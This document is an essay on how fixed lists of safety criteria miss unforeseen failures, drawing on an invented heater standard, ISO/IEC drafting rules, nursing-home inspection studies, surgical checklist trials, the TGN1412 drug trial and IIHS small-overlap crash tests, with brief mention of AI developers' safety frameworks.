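# Fixed lists of criteria in safety standards and the failures they do not foresee

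## Safety standards, criteria and failure modes

A safety standard sets out the requirements a product, system or organisation must meet to count as acceptably safe. Household appliances, lifts, medical devices and weapons systems all have them, and since 2023 several artificial intelligence developers have published similar documents about their own models. Many standards are lists of criteria, each of which a product either meets or does not meet. A standard is a fixed list if its authors set all the criteria in advance and meeting them all is enough to pass.

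Committees build such lists out of what they know: accident records, recalls, test results, dangers that an expert can foresee. A product can also hurt someone in a way that nobody on the committee had in mind, and it may do so after passing every item. How serious a problem this is depends a good deal on how the authors word the list and what they allow to happen around it, so it helps to have a small one in view. Here is a made-up standard for portable electric heaters in homes (the numbers are made up too):

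1. The outer case consists of steel at least 0.8 mm thick.
2. After an hour at full power in free air, no part that a user can touch is hotter than 80 °C.
3. The heater stops drawing current within five seconds of tipping over.
4. The power cord withstands a pull of 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack, for one minute.
5. No opening in the grille admits a rod 8 mm across.

### Who writes standards and who enforces them

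The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both worldwide federations of national standards bodies, write many of the best-known standards. Technical committees draft them, and any member body interested in a committee's subject has a right to join it. The 2021 ISO/IEC drafting rules define a standard as a document based on consensus, approved by a recognised body and meant for "common and repeated use". Under the same rules, a requirement conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", and nobody who deviates from them can claim conformance.

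A standard of this sort is not binding until a law or a contract refers to it. In its provisions on technical barriers to trade, the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* uses "standard" for a document with which compliance is voluntary and "technical regulation" for one with which it is mandatory. In ordinary usage, both are called standards. The heater standard would become binding if, for example, a parliament banned the sale of heaters that fail it, or a chain of shops wrote it into its purchasing contracts. Market inspectors and courts would then enforce the ban, and the shops would enforce their contracts.

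The WTO calls the process of checking whether a heater meets the items conformity assessment, which includes sampling, testing, inspection, accreditation and approval. A laboratory might take six heaters off the production line, tip them over, hang weights from their cords and push a rod at their grilles before a certification body approves the model. The laboratory only compares the heater with the five items. Someone else is responsible for deciding whether those are the right five, and after the standard is published, there may be no one with that responsibility.

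### Hazards, failure modes and scope

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards committees, defines harm as injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, a heater's glowing element is a hazard and a burnt hand is a harm, and the risk is larger in a nursery than in an office.

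A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can go wrong. The thermostat sticks, or the cord frays where it enters the case. Nothing has to break, though. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, separates accidents in which a component fails from accidents that arise in the interaction between components. She reports that an assessment of an American missile defence system turned up so many routes to an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months, and that in many of them every component was working exactly as intended. (The assessment used a method of her own, and the account is hers, but the existence of such routes doesn't depend on whose method found them.)

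The heater can fail in the same way. Suppose a maker adds a wireless control so that the owner can turn the heater on by phone before coming home. While the owner is at work, a towel slides off a chair onto the heater. The owner turns the heater on, and the towel catches fire. The phone, the switch and the heating element all worked as designed. The heater also meets all five items, because the temperature test is done in free air and the other four items don't deal with objects lying on the heater.

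The towel fire falls within the standard's scope, the range of products and uses to which it applies, because it involved a portable heater in a home. ISO/IEC require standards to be complete "within the limits specified by their scope", so the standard's failure to cover this fire is a shortcoming by the drafters' own rule. A fire in a stable full of straw would not reveal a shortcoming, because the standard was never meant to cover that use.

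The word "safe" is ambiguous about unforeseen hazards. Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents. ISO/IEC define it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where society's current values settle what is tolerable, but their guide adds that "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide's two statements agree as long as people have recognised all the serious hazards. A heater with a serious hazard that nobody has noticed is unsafe by the formal definition but safe by the added explanation. A committee can only address hazards that people have recognised, but the buyer presumably wants freedom from any intolerable risk.

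### Four ways to specify safety

A safety standard can prescribe a design, set a measured level of performance, require a process, or state a goal. The table shows how each approach would address the risk of a heater starting a fire.

| Approach | Possible wording | What a checker examines | Who must think of further fire dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The base contains a tilt switch that cuts the live wire | The parts | The committee |
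| Performance | The heater stops drawing current within five seconds of tipping over | A test on the finished heater | The committee |
| Process | The maker searches for ways the heater could start a fire, and records each one and the response to it | The maker's records | The maker |
| Goal | The heater does not start a fire in normal use or foreseeable misuse | The maker's evidence | The maker |

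Official drafting policy favours performance requirements over design requirements. In the ISO/IEC example, a design requirement for a table would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would call for stability and strength under a stated test. The WTO code of practice for standards bodies contains the same preference. The purpose is to leave room for innovation. Item 1 of the heater standard rules out an aluminium case, however good it is, which benefits nobody. Where a committee does have to name a material, under the drafting rules it should add a phrase admitting any other material "proved to be equally suitable".

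Replacing a design requirement with a performance requirement can remove protection. Steel resists blows and doesn't burn. If the committee replaces item 1 with "the case withstands a blow of five joules", a plastic case may pass, and plastic may burn. The old wording protected against a danger the committee never wrote down, because specifying a material brings in all its properties, while a performance test measures only one. ISO/IEC appear to have this kind of loss in mind when they warn drafters not to omit important features inadvertently from performance requirements. They also concede that performance testing can be long and costly.

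A process requirement is a duty to carry out a procedure, whatever the results. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, study such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. The regulator directs firms to plan for a public goal and gives them flexibility in how to reach it. The American military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, is another example. As Leveson describes it, the developer must write a safety plan, which the customer approves, and must identify and track hazards throughout the system's life. The standard specifies the tasks but not how to do them, and the customer can choose the tasks that suit the system.

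A goal-based standard states the safety result and leaves the means to the developer, who may have to defend the product in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Leveson puts goals and performance levels in one class because both leave the design open, but for the heater they differ a lot. A tester can check with a weight and a stopwatch whether the cord withstands 100 newtons for a minute, but no test can establish whether the heater "does not start a fire". The ISO/IEC drafting rules admit only requirements that someone can verify, so they would not allow the goal alone as a requirement.

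The right-hand column of the table matters most for dangers that nobody has yet listed. According to ISO/IEC, the "critical issue" for drafters is whether the committee assesses the risks of specific, known hazards or the manufacturer assesses the risks of hazards it identifies itself. Under the five items, the maker of the wireless heater has no reason to think about towels. A duty to search for fire dangers gives the maker a reason, but does not guarantee a good search. Engineers disagree about which arrangement works better. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, trace the disagreement to the two sides' different assumptions about regulation. They ask whether evidence could decide between these assumptions, but reach no definitive answer.

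### Closed, frozen and mechanical lists

Calling a list "fixed" can mean that it is closed, frozen or mechanical. A list is closed if nothing outside it counts towards the verdict, frozen if nobody revises it, and mechanical if a checker applies its items without judgement. The heater standard is all three if its committee dissolves after publication. A list can have any two of these properties without the third.

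Suppose the committee keeps meeting every January to add items and change numbers. The list is no longer frozen, but it remains closed and mechanical between meetings. An inspector who notices the towel problem in February still has to pass the heater.

Now leave the committee dissolved and reword item 4 as "the power cord is of adequate strength". An inspector must decide what is adequate, so the list has stopped being mechanical. It is still closed, since the inspector's judgement extends to cords and to nothing else, and it is still frozen. (Real drafters may not write this. The ISO/IEC rules forbid "of adequate strength" by name, as a subjective phrase.)

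To open the list, a standard needs a residual clause, a provision that covers dangers the specific items do not name. The usual form, "and the heater presents no other serious danger", also requires judgement, which is probably why people tend to assume that only a closed list can be applied mechanically. But a standard could instead say that "a model fails if two heaters of that model have started fires in homes." A clerk can apply this clause by counting, and it never needs revision, yet it covers towels, wireless controls and causes that no one has thought of. Its drawback is that two homes must have fires before the model fails. The clause is formally a sixth item on a list that is still closed, but it opens the set of dangers that can lead to a fail, which is what matters for unforeseen failures.

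The clause about "equally suitable" materials only widens what a list accepts. It allows a good aluminium heater to pass but gives no grounds for failing a dangerous steel one.

Whether a list is fixed can also depend on how a document cites it. Under the ISO/IEC convention, a dated reference applies only to the edition cited, while an undated reference applies to the latest edition. If a law follows the same convention and cites the 2014 edition of a heater standard, manufacturers may have to meet the 2014 criteria for decades, even if the committee revises the standard every year.

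Distinguishing the senses can keep people from answering the wrong objection. Defenders who point out that lists are revised answer the objection that lists are frozen, but not the objection that they are closed, because heaters with unlisted hazards can still be sold before the next revision.

### Criteria lists and operating checklists

Pilots run through a checklist before take-off, and surgical teams run through one before the first incision. These checklists are well regarded, but they serve a different purpose from the heater standard. They remind trained people of steps they already know but might forget under pressure, whereas a criteria list is used to judge a finished product. If the pilots' checklist omits a step, their training still covers it, and nobody treats a completed checklist as certification of the aircraft. However, a product with a defect that a closed criteria list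 doesn't cover will pass.

The ISO/IEC drafting rules contain both criteria and a checklist. The clauses that use the word "shall" are criteria for an acceptable standard. The checklist, for writers and editors, is in an annex labelled "informative", meaning that it is not binding. The same words can also serve both purposes. For example, a factory might print the five heater items on a card to remind assembly workers what to look at. Evidence that checklists reduce forgetting in cockpits and operating theatres is at best weak evidence that a list of criteria will stop dangerous products, because forgetting a known step is a different problem from never having thought of a danger.

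### What "unanticipated" means

A failure is unanticipated if the standard contains no criterion written to prevent or detect it. By this definition, a failure can be unanticipated even if some engineers know the danger well. For example, someone at a rival firm may have written a memo about wireless heaters and towels years ago, and the committee may have read it and decided that the case was too rare or the test too expensive.

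Drafting rules sometimes force a standard to omit a known failure. ISO/IEC forbid drafters to specify a product's lifetime or reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Even if every heater engineer knows that a certain insulation turns brittle after fifteen years, the item stays out if no quick test exists, and the standard does not cover the resulting fires. ISO/IEC also caution committees that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk, so a clean record does not prove that a standard's criteria are complete.

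Some criteria can detect failures that the committee did not anticipate. A new type of motor might overheat the case through some unfamiliar mechanism, and the heater would then fail item 2, which limits the temperature of the case whatever the cause. Other criteria, like the width of the grille, cover little beyond the dangers that prompted them.

Developers of AI models face the same difficulty with less accident history to draw on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas of capability to track for severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by August 2026. Heaters and AI models both raise the question of how far criteria set in advance can govern dangers they do not include, and what must supplement or replace them where they cannot.

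## What fixed lists do well, and what they cost

Committees have good reasons to write closed lists, even though they know that a heater can hurt someone in a way no item covers. A technician with a weight and a stopwatch can run the cord and tilt tests in a morning without knowing why 100 newtons is the right figure. Two laboratories should get the same result from the same heater, so a small maker gets the same treatment as a large one. The designer can also order the right cord before building anything, instead of learning at certification that the inspector finds it flimsy.

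Fixed lists also make it harder to relax a requirement when money is at stake. Suppose a maker has 40,000 heaters in a warehouse in October, and they take six seconds to switch off after tipping over. They fail item 3, and there isn't much to discuss. If the standard had asked for a switch-off "within a reasonable time", the sales director could reasonably argue for selling them, since six seconds is probably about as safe as five. An engineer would have to win that argument, and then another next year about seven seconds. Discretionary wording in some AI developers' safety policies leaves room for the same kind of argument.

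According to the Health Foundation, Robert Francis, the barrister who wrote an official report on patient safety in England, wanted accessible rules setting a minimum standard of care, backed by vigorous enforcement. The Berwick report, from a group chaired by an experienced clinician, took a very different view of how rules can affect a hospital's culture.

### When a rule is cheaper than a judgement

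Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and standards, such as an order to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards of this kind are called "broad norms" here to avoid confusion with safety standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a broad norm its content afterwards, when a case comes up. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to find out in advance what a safe speed is, but a broad norm takes more work to apply, because every driver and every court has to work out what "reasonable" means. A rule is therefore more efficient when many drivers face much the same question, and a broad norm is more efficient when the question is rare or looks different each time.

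Suppose, using invented figures, that the committee spends £200,000 researching and drafting its five items for heaters, and a laboratory charges £100 to test each model. A broad norm, "the heater is safe in ordinary home use", costs only £10,000 to draft, but an expert must then study each model for £2,100. For *n* models, the list costs 200,000 + 100*n* pounds and the norm costs 10,000 + 2,100*n*, so they cost the same at 95 models. With 20 models, the norm is far cheaper (£52,000 against £202,000), but with 1,000 the list is cheaper (£300,000 against £2.11 million).

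Those figures apply only if one set of items suits every heater. If there are ten kinds of use, such as in bathrooms, caravans and workshops, and each needs its own research, drafting costs £2 million and the break-even point rises from 95 models to 995.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 models have a new feature, like the wireless control, that makes them dangerous in a way no item on the list covers. Each one that reaches the shops causes £300,000 of damage on average. All ten pass the list, so its total cost rises from £300,000 to £3.3 million. The norm's total stays at £2.11 million if the experts catch all ten, but they may miss some. If they catch a share *q* of them, the norm costs 2.11 + 3(1 − *q*) million pounds, which is less than the list costs only if *q* is above about 0.6.

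Nobody knows *q*, and it may be low, because an expert who has never seen a wireless heater may not think of towels either. But the share of dangerous models that experts must catch to be worth their fees falls as the damage grows. If each dangerous model does £1 million of damage, catching 18% of them is enough, so even experts with rather poor judgement can be worth hiring where the unlisted harms are large.

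In this example, combining the list and the norm works better than using either alone. The laboratory tests every model against the list, and a clerk looks over each one for £50 and sends any that look unusual to an expert. If the clerk spots all ten and the experts catch six of them, the total cost is about £1.6 million, roughly half what either costs alone with the same experts. The weak point is the clerk, who can easily notice a wireless control but not a new plastic inside the switch that looks just like the old one.

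Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, a point he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, and a court can apply a broad norm crudely. People who call rules crude are often comparing a short rule with a careful judge, and a longer rule might resolve their complaint. But a longer rule would not have prevented the towel fire, because the committee could have listed 500 items, covering every circumstance its members could think of, and still left out the one that led to the fire.

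Kaplow's courts decide after harm has occurred, so a judge would already know from the fire that towels are a hazard. An expert who examines a heater before it goes on sale knows its design, which the committee did not, but has no accident to learn from. The case for judging late therefore only partly applies to certification, which is meant to prevent the first accident.

### Catching too much and too little

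The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. Steel cases usually resist blows and flames, so item 1 requires steel. A rule is over-inclusive when it rules out things that do not threaten its purpose, such as a good aluminium case, and under-inclusive when it allows things that do. The five items together are under-inclusive because they allow the heater that set fire to the towel.

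Over-inclusion can spoil the consistency that people want from rules. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes a nursing-home inspection in Chicago, where the regulations forbade a man and a woman in adjoining rooms to share a toilet. Neither of the residents involved could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them both. The inspector ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

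Schauer argues that if inspectors followed the purpose whenever it conflicted with the rule, the purpose would decide every case. A rule constrains people only if they follow it in some cases where it gives the wrong result. He thinks accepting those results can be worthwhile, because people who are allowed to depart from a rule will sometimes do so wrongly, and some, like the maker with the full warehouse, have a motive to depart from it.

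A safety committee can treat the two errors differently, however. It could forbid inspectors to pass a heater that misses any item but still let them fail one that meets all five. The sales director then could not negotiate over six seconds, and an inspector who thought of towels could fail the heater because of them. Makers would presumably object, since meeting the list would no longer guarantee a pass. They already have more reason to complain about over-inclusion than anyone has to complain about under-inclusion. A maker whose aluminium heater fails knows it at once and can afford a lawyer, whereas the people whom an unlisted hazard will injure do not yet know that they will be injured.

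### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a different difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor count. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. Hart called this their "open texture", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

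Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the fringe. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park were thinking of cars and wanted quiet. They never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car, so someone has to make a new choice when a toy car turns up.

Every list leaves some cases unclear. For example, it is unclear whether a heater that slides off a shelf and lands upright has "tipped over". Numerical criteria reduce the number of unclear cases but don't eliminate them, since a steel case may be 0.8 mm thick in the middle of a panel and thinner at a bend. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched four American nurses who were choosing which residents to examine debate for 37 minutes whether group therapy counted as "physical therapy", before a call to their supervisor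 settled the question.

That call is roughly what open texture requires. Someone must have the authority to decide doubtful cases, and their decisions can then guide later inspectors. So no list can be wholly mechanical, but that is no reason to give up on lists. Hart was arguing partly against sceptics who concluded from hard cases that rules don't really bind anyone. A rule against vehicles in the park still excludes cars, even if it is unclear whether it covers roller skates.

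When an inspector applies the five items to the wireless heater, it clearly passes. The towel fire is therefore not a case of open texture, because there is no doubt about how any word in the list applies to the heater.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, argued that an interpreter cannot read a rule without asking what it is for. His example was a working military truck that local patriots mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet the ban may not have been meant for it. An inspector who followed Fuller could fail the wireless heater because the five items exist to prevent fires. But the inspector would in effect be adding a residual clause that the committee did not write, and makers could no longer tell from the text what will pass. It seems better for the committee to decide openly whether it wants such a clause.

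Hart's point about unsettled aims applies to unforeseen hazards. Even if someone had mentioned wireless heaters to the committee, it would still have had to decide how much fire risk to accept so that people could come home to a warm room.

### The surgical checklist trials

Surgical checklists are reminders rather than criteria, but they are the best-studied lists in medicine. The studies show how much a list's effect depends on the people using it.

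*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight cities, rich and poor, introduced the World Health Organization's checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% among about 3,700 patients before the change to 0.8% among almost 4,000 after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compares the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures in all. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. A later study, *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, puts the relative falls in deaths at 47% for the eight hospitals and 8.5% for Ontario.

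Part of the gap may come from the design of the eight-hospital study. It had no control group, and the teams knew that researchers were watching, so some of the improvement may have had causes other than the checklist. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The margin of error in the Ontario result includes a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, so the result does not show that the checklist did nothing.

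The other explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without the habits that make it work. They introduced it under public pressure and reported very high compliance, but a ticked box does not prove that the surgeon stopped and listened. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017) take this view in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*. They call population-wide results "uneven", say that effective use requires surgical teams to change their behaviour, and built a twelve-part programme for South Carolina's hospitals around that idea. Several of them had worked on the eight-hospital study and so had a stake in this explanation, but it is plausible.

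According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths in Scotland, with no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. That comparison makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme.

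*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, shows that the wider record is mixed. In one of those studies, which covered 6,935 American patients, the death rate barely changed (0.9% before the checklist, 1.0% after). Infections after colorectal operations halved, but the other six specialties showed no clear change, and one striking result among that many comparisons is weak evidence. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist and related postoperative outcomes*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, links use of the checklist to fewer deaths around the time of surgery, but well-run facilities may simply be more likely both to use a checklist and to keep patients alive.

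### Thirty-one broad items against five hundred narrow ones

Nursing homes provide more direct evidence because their inspectors use criteria to judge an institution. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad items, requiring, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home have a "homelike environment". American inspectors had over 500 federal items by 1986, and most were checking more than a thousand once state rules were added. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected the Australian items to produce inconsistent ratings and were embarrassed by them when they talked to American regulators, but they changed their minds because of their data.

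In the Australian study, an experienced nurse inspected each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three, without discussing the ratings. They rated every item as met, action required or urgent action required. On the homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. For the total score across all 31 items, the reliability coefficient (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.93 before any discussion.

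The American studies came out much worse:

| Where | Homes | Gap between the two inspections | Share of cited deficiencies that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% (of those the first team cited) |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |

Homes might have fixed some problems between visits, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more deficiencies than the first.

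Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than 100 inspections and concluded that the number of items was itself a cause. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so inspectors forgot some entirely and used a familiar few again and again. Typically, a team decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to put it under ("What will we call it? How about 1220 A?"). The leader then ticked everything else as met without reading it. One team thought the food problems were so serious that it wanted to leave them to a dietician, so it rated all the dietary items as met. The dietician came two weeks later and failed the home on many of those items.

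This weakens the argument that lists are hard to bargain away. Inspectors with hundreds of overlapping rules can record the same fault as a serious breach, a trivial one or several at once, and some told the researchers that they based their choice on how hard the home seemed to be trying. The heater's tilt test leaves no such choice, but it is on a list of only five items. A list seems to be hard to bargain away only if it is short enough for people to apply all of it.

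The comparison between the two countries is less reliable than the percentages suggest, because the Australian figures count agreement on every item, including passes, while the American ones count only the faults. In Wisconsin the two teams cited 437 deficiencies and disagreed on 92% of them, or about 20 per home. If they had roughly 500 items to rate, they gave the same verdict on about 96% of them, which is higher than the Australian figure for the homelike environment. Such agreement means little when inspectors tick most items without reading them, but it shows how much the result depends on the measure. But Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that the Australian raters agreed on failures as often as on passes, so a common measure would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

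Other differences between the Australian and American inspections could explain some of the gap in agreement between inspectors. The Australian inspections took place at the same time, and the American results improve as the time between visits shrinks. About 93% of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the 31 items, so understanding of the wording was unusually widely shared. The study covered two states and did not test whether inspectors from different states would agree, which the researchers doubted. They also concede that all the samples were small and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

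A Wisconsin pilot is consistent with their result and avoids the comparison between countries. Five two-person teams of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78. Their ratings were not significantly related to the number of deficiencies government inspectors had found in the same homes.

The 31 Australian items were still a list fixed in advance, but the Australians did not apply it mechanically, and they chose items so broad that most harm to a resident would fall under at least one. This helped with faults that nobody had foreseen. Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that two nurses who are free to follow their suspicions will both tend to notice serious neglect, including kinds that the designers of a protocol never imagined. In New York, by contrast, the official evaluation recorded one inspector's extra effort as a source of unreliability.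 She had watched staff treat a resident's bedsore and found that it was getting worse, while the protocol called only for a look at the chart.

Yet two inspectors can also agree because neither looked closely. American inspectors had to observe a sample of drug rounds, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not have to, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their visits consistently missed these errors. Medication mistakes were a known danger, and a specific instruction to watch for them worked better than a general concern for residents' health.

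## How failures get past a fixed list

A fixed list can miss a danger that the committee did not know about, but it can also fail to stop one that the committee foresaw and wrote an item against. A harmful product can pass the list in at least four ways, and a longer list prevents some of them much better than others.

### Four routes

In the simplest case, the list has no item meant to prevent or detect the failure. If the paint on a heater gives off a poisonous gas when hot, the heater still passes, because none of the five items concerns gas.

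In a bad interaction, the product meets every item on the list and each part works as specified, but the parts combine harmfully with each other, the user or the surroundings. The wireless heater under the towel is an example.

Many items test a proxy, something measurable that stands in for safety. Makers can improve the measurement without improving safety to match. Suppose laboratories always tip heaters forwards when they check item 3. A maker can save money with a switch that senses only forward tilts, and its heaters will pass but stay on when knocked over backwards.

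An unsafe product can fairly pass a test for the right hazard if the link between passing and safety depends on a false assumption. For example, the committee may have chosen an 8 mm rod for the grille test in the mistaken belief that no child's finger is thinner than that. An assumption can also become false after the standard is written. The cord test may assume that a plug comes out of the wall before the pull reaches 100 newtons, which stops being true when builders start fitting sockets that lock.

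Failures that get past a list through an optimised proxy or a false assumption are not always strictly unanticipated, since someone may well have written an item to prevent them. A single accident can get past the list in several ways. The towel fire involved both a missing hazard and a bad interaction, and the committee may also have assumed that someone is in the room whenever a heater comes on, which was true until makers added wireless controls.

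### Telling the routes apart

After an injury, an investigator can check whether any item on the list was meant to prevent it. If none was, the list omitted the hazard. She can then check each part against its own specification. If every part conforms, the parts also interacted badly.

If the list has an item covering the failure, an investigator can repeat that item's test with small changes. For example, a heater may switch off when it falls forwards, as in the test, but not when it falls backwards. This difference suggests that the design was optimised for the test rather than for the safety it is meant to measure, especially if models from before the test existed don't show the same difference. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because engineers who only tip heaters forwards will find and fix only the faults that show up that way.

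Sometimes a product has hurt someone even though it does equally well in every variant of the test. The fault then probably lies in the inference from passing the test to being safe, so the investigator should list the assumptions behind that inference and check each one, which can take years.

### TGN1412: a test on the wrong cells

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It acts on CD28, a receptor that helps activate the immune system's T cells. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the developers expected the drug, based on experiments in mice, to mainly increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells.

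The main evidence of safety came from animals. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* describes macaque monkeys as close to a gold standard for such tests at the time, and reports that the monkeys showed no sign of toxicity from TGN1412. According to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, the first official findings after the trial appeared to clear the company, the contractor that ran the trial, and the safety and ethics committees.

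The men began to fall ill within minutes. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours with a life-threatening release of cytokines, the molecules that drive inflammation. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts the search for a cause. Britain's medicines regulator established that the drug was pure and correctly made. Researchers then suspected that the drug bound less tightly to monkey CD28 because it differed from the human version by up to 4%, but the two versions turned out to be identical. A probable explanation came only in 2010. Effector memory T cells stay in the tissues after an infection and release inflammatory cytokines when reactivated. In humans these cells carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it as they mature, which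 nobody knew in 2006. The drug therefore had nothing to act on in these cells in the monkeys, so it passed the monkey tests.

Tests on laboratory rodents could not have revealed the danger either, in their case because the animals live in such clean conditions that they never meet the infections that produce effector memory T cells. As an invented example, suppose monkeys and mice each miss one dangerous drug in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss only one drug in a hundred. If they tend to miss the same drugs, as happened here, both may miss one in ten, and testing the second species adds nothing.

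The starting dose had the same weakness. The review *TGN1412* criticises setting the first human dose at a fraction of the highest dose that does animals no harm. A monkey that lacks the drug's target may tolerate every dose the laboratory tries. Dividing the highest dose by ten looks equally cautious whether the laboratory stops at 100 units or at 1,000, but people get 10 units in the first case and 100 in the second.

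*Living in LALA land?* points out that scientists already knew antibodies of this kind could release inflammatory cytokines, though hindsight makes some of this look easier to foresee than it was. It also argues that they underestimated the part played by receptors that bind the antibody's other end. The review of the trial's lessons mentions too few tests on human cells and a low-level cytokine release in the monkeys that should have prompted more caution. That release is hard to reconcile with the report of no toxicity, unless it was too weak to be counted. A list of pass marks makes no provision for a result that is slightly worrying but still a pass.

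An expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, recreated the effect in the laboratory and made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, *British Medical Journal*). One was to give the first dose to one person and wait before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Society's *Expert Scientific Group* (2006) asked for exceptional care with very novel biological molecules, agents whose action depends heavily on the species, and drugs aimed at the immune system. TGN1412 belonged to all three classes. These classes are useful criteria because they identify drugs for which the usual assumptions have had little testing, even when nobody knows which assumption is false.

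### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that car insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them from good to poor. For years, one of its main tests was the moderate-overlap crash, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012, virtually every model earned a good rating in it. But IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small-overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits a tree, a pole or another car.

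That year IIHS added a test in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact largely misses the structure that absorbs the energy in a wider crash, a hazard the existing list of tests had left out. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that in the first results about 10% of the vehicles were rated good and 40% poor. It is hard to tell from these figures whether makers had also been designing for the 40%-overlap test at the expense of narrower crashes, because a small-overlap crash is more difficult to survive in any car.

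Makers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. But IIHS had always put the barrier on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all rated good on the driver's side. On the passenger's side, one was good, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, was poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

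Not all of these lower ratings come from one-sided strengthening. The brackets for the pedals and steering wheel brace the driver's side of any car. The Buick Encore's structure held up almost identically on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. For two other models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. That leaves four vehicles with large structural gaps, and in two of them the engineers could see the asymmetry once they removed the bumper covers.

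IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Organisations in countries that drive on the left already run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so a maker with global sales has to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it routinely tested just one side. The RAV4 protected both sides about equally in the moderate-overlap test but not in the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, and the pedal brackets may matter more in a corner crash, but these results are what we would expect if makers design for the test.

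The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government bases policy on them, and people now apply "Goodhart's law" to measures of all kinds. It applies to safety standards because makers can save money by improving only what is tested. Suppose a maker builds 200,000 cars a year and strengthening one side of a car costs £30. Strengthening both sides costs £12 million a year, while strengthening only the tested side costs £6 million and earns the same rating. Before the test, makers had little reason to strengthen only one side, so a strong left side was good evidence of a strong right side. It became weaker evidence once makers could earn the rating by strengthening the left side alone.

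Makers could improve the driver's side first without deceiving anyone. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, says it had encouraged them to do so if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. That was arguably the right order, since every car in use has a driver, but more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014.

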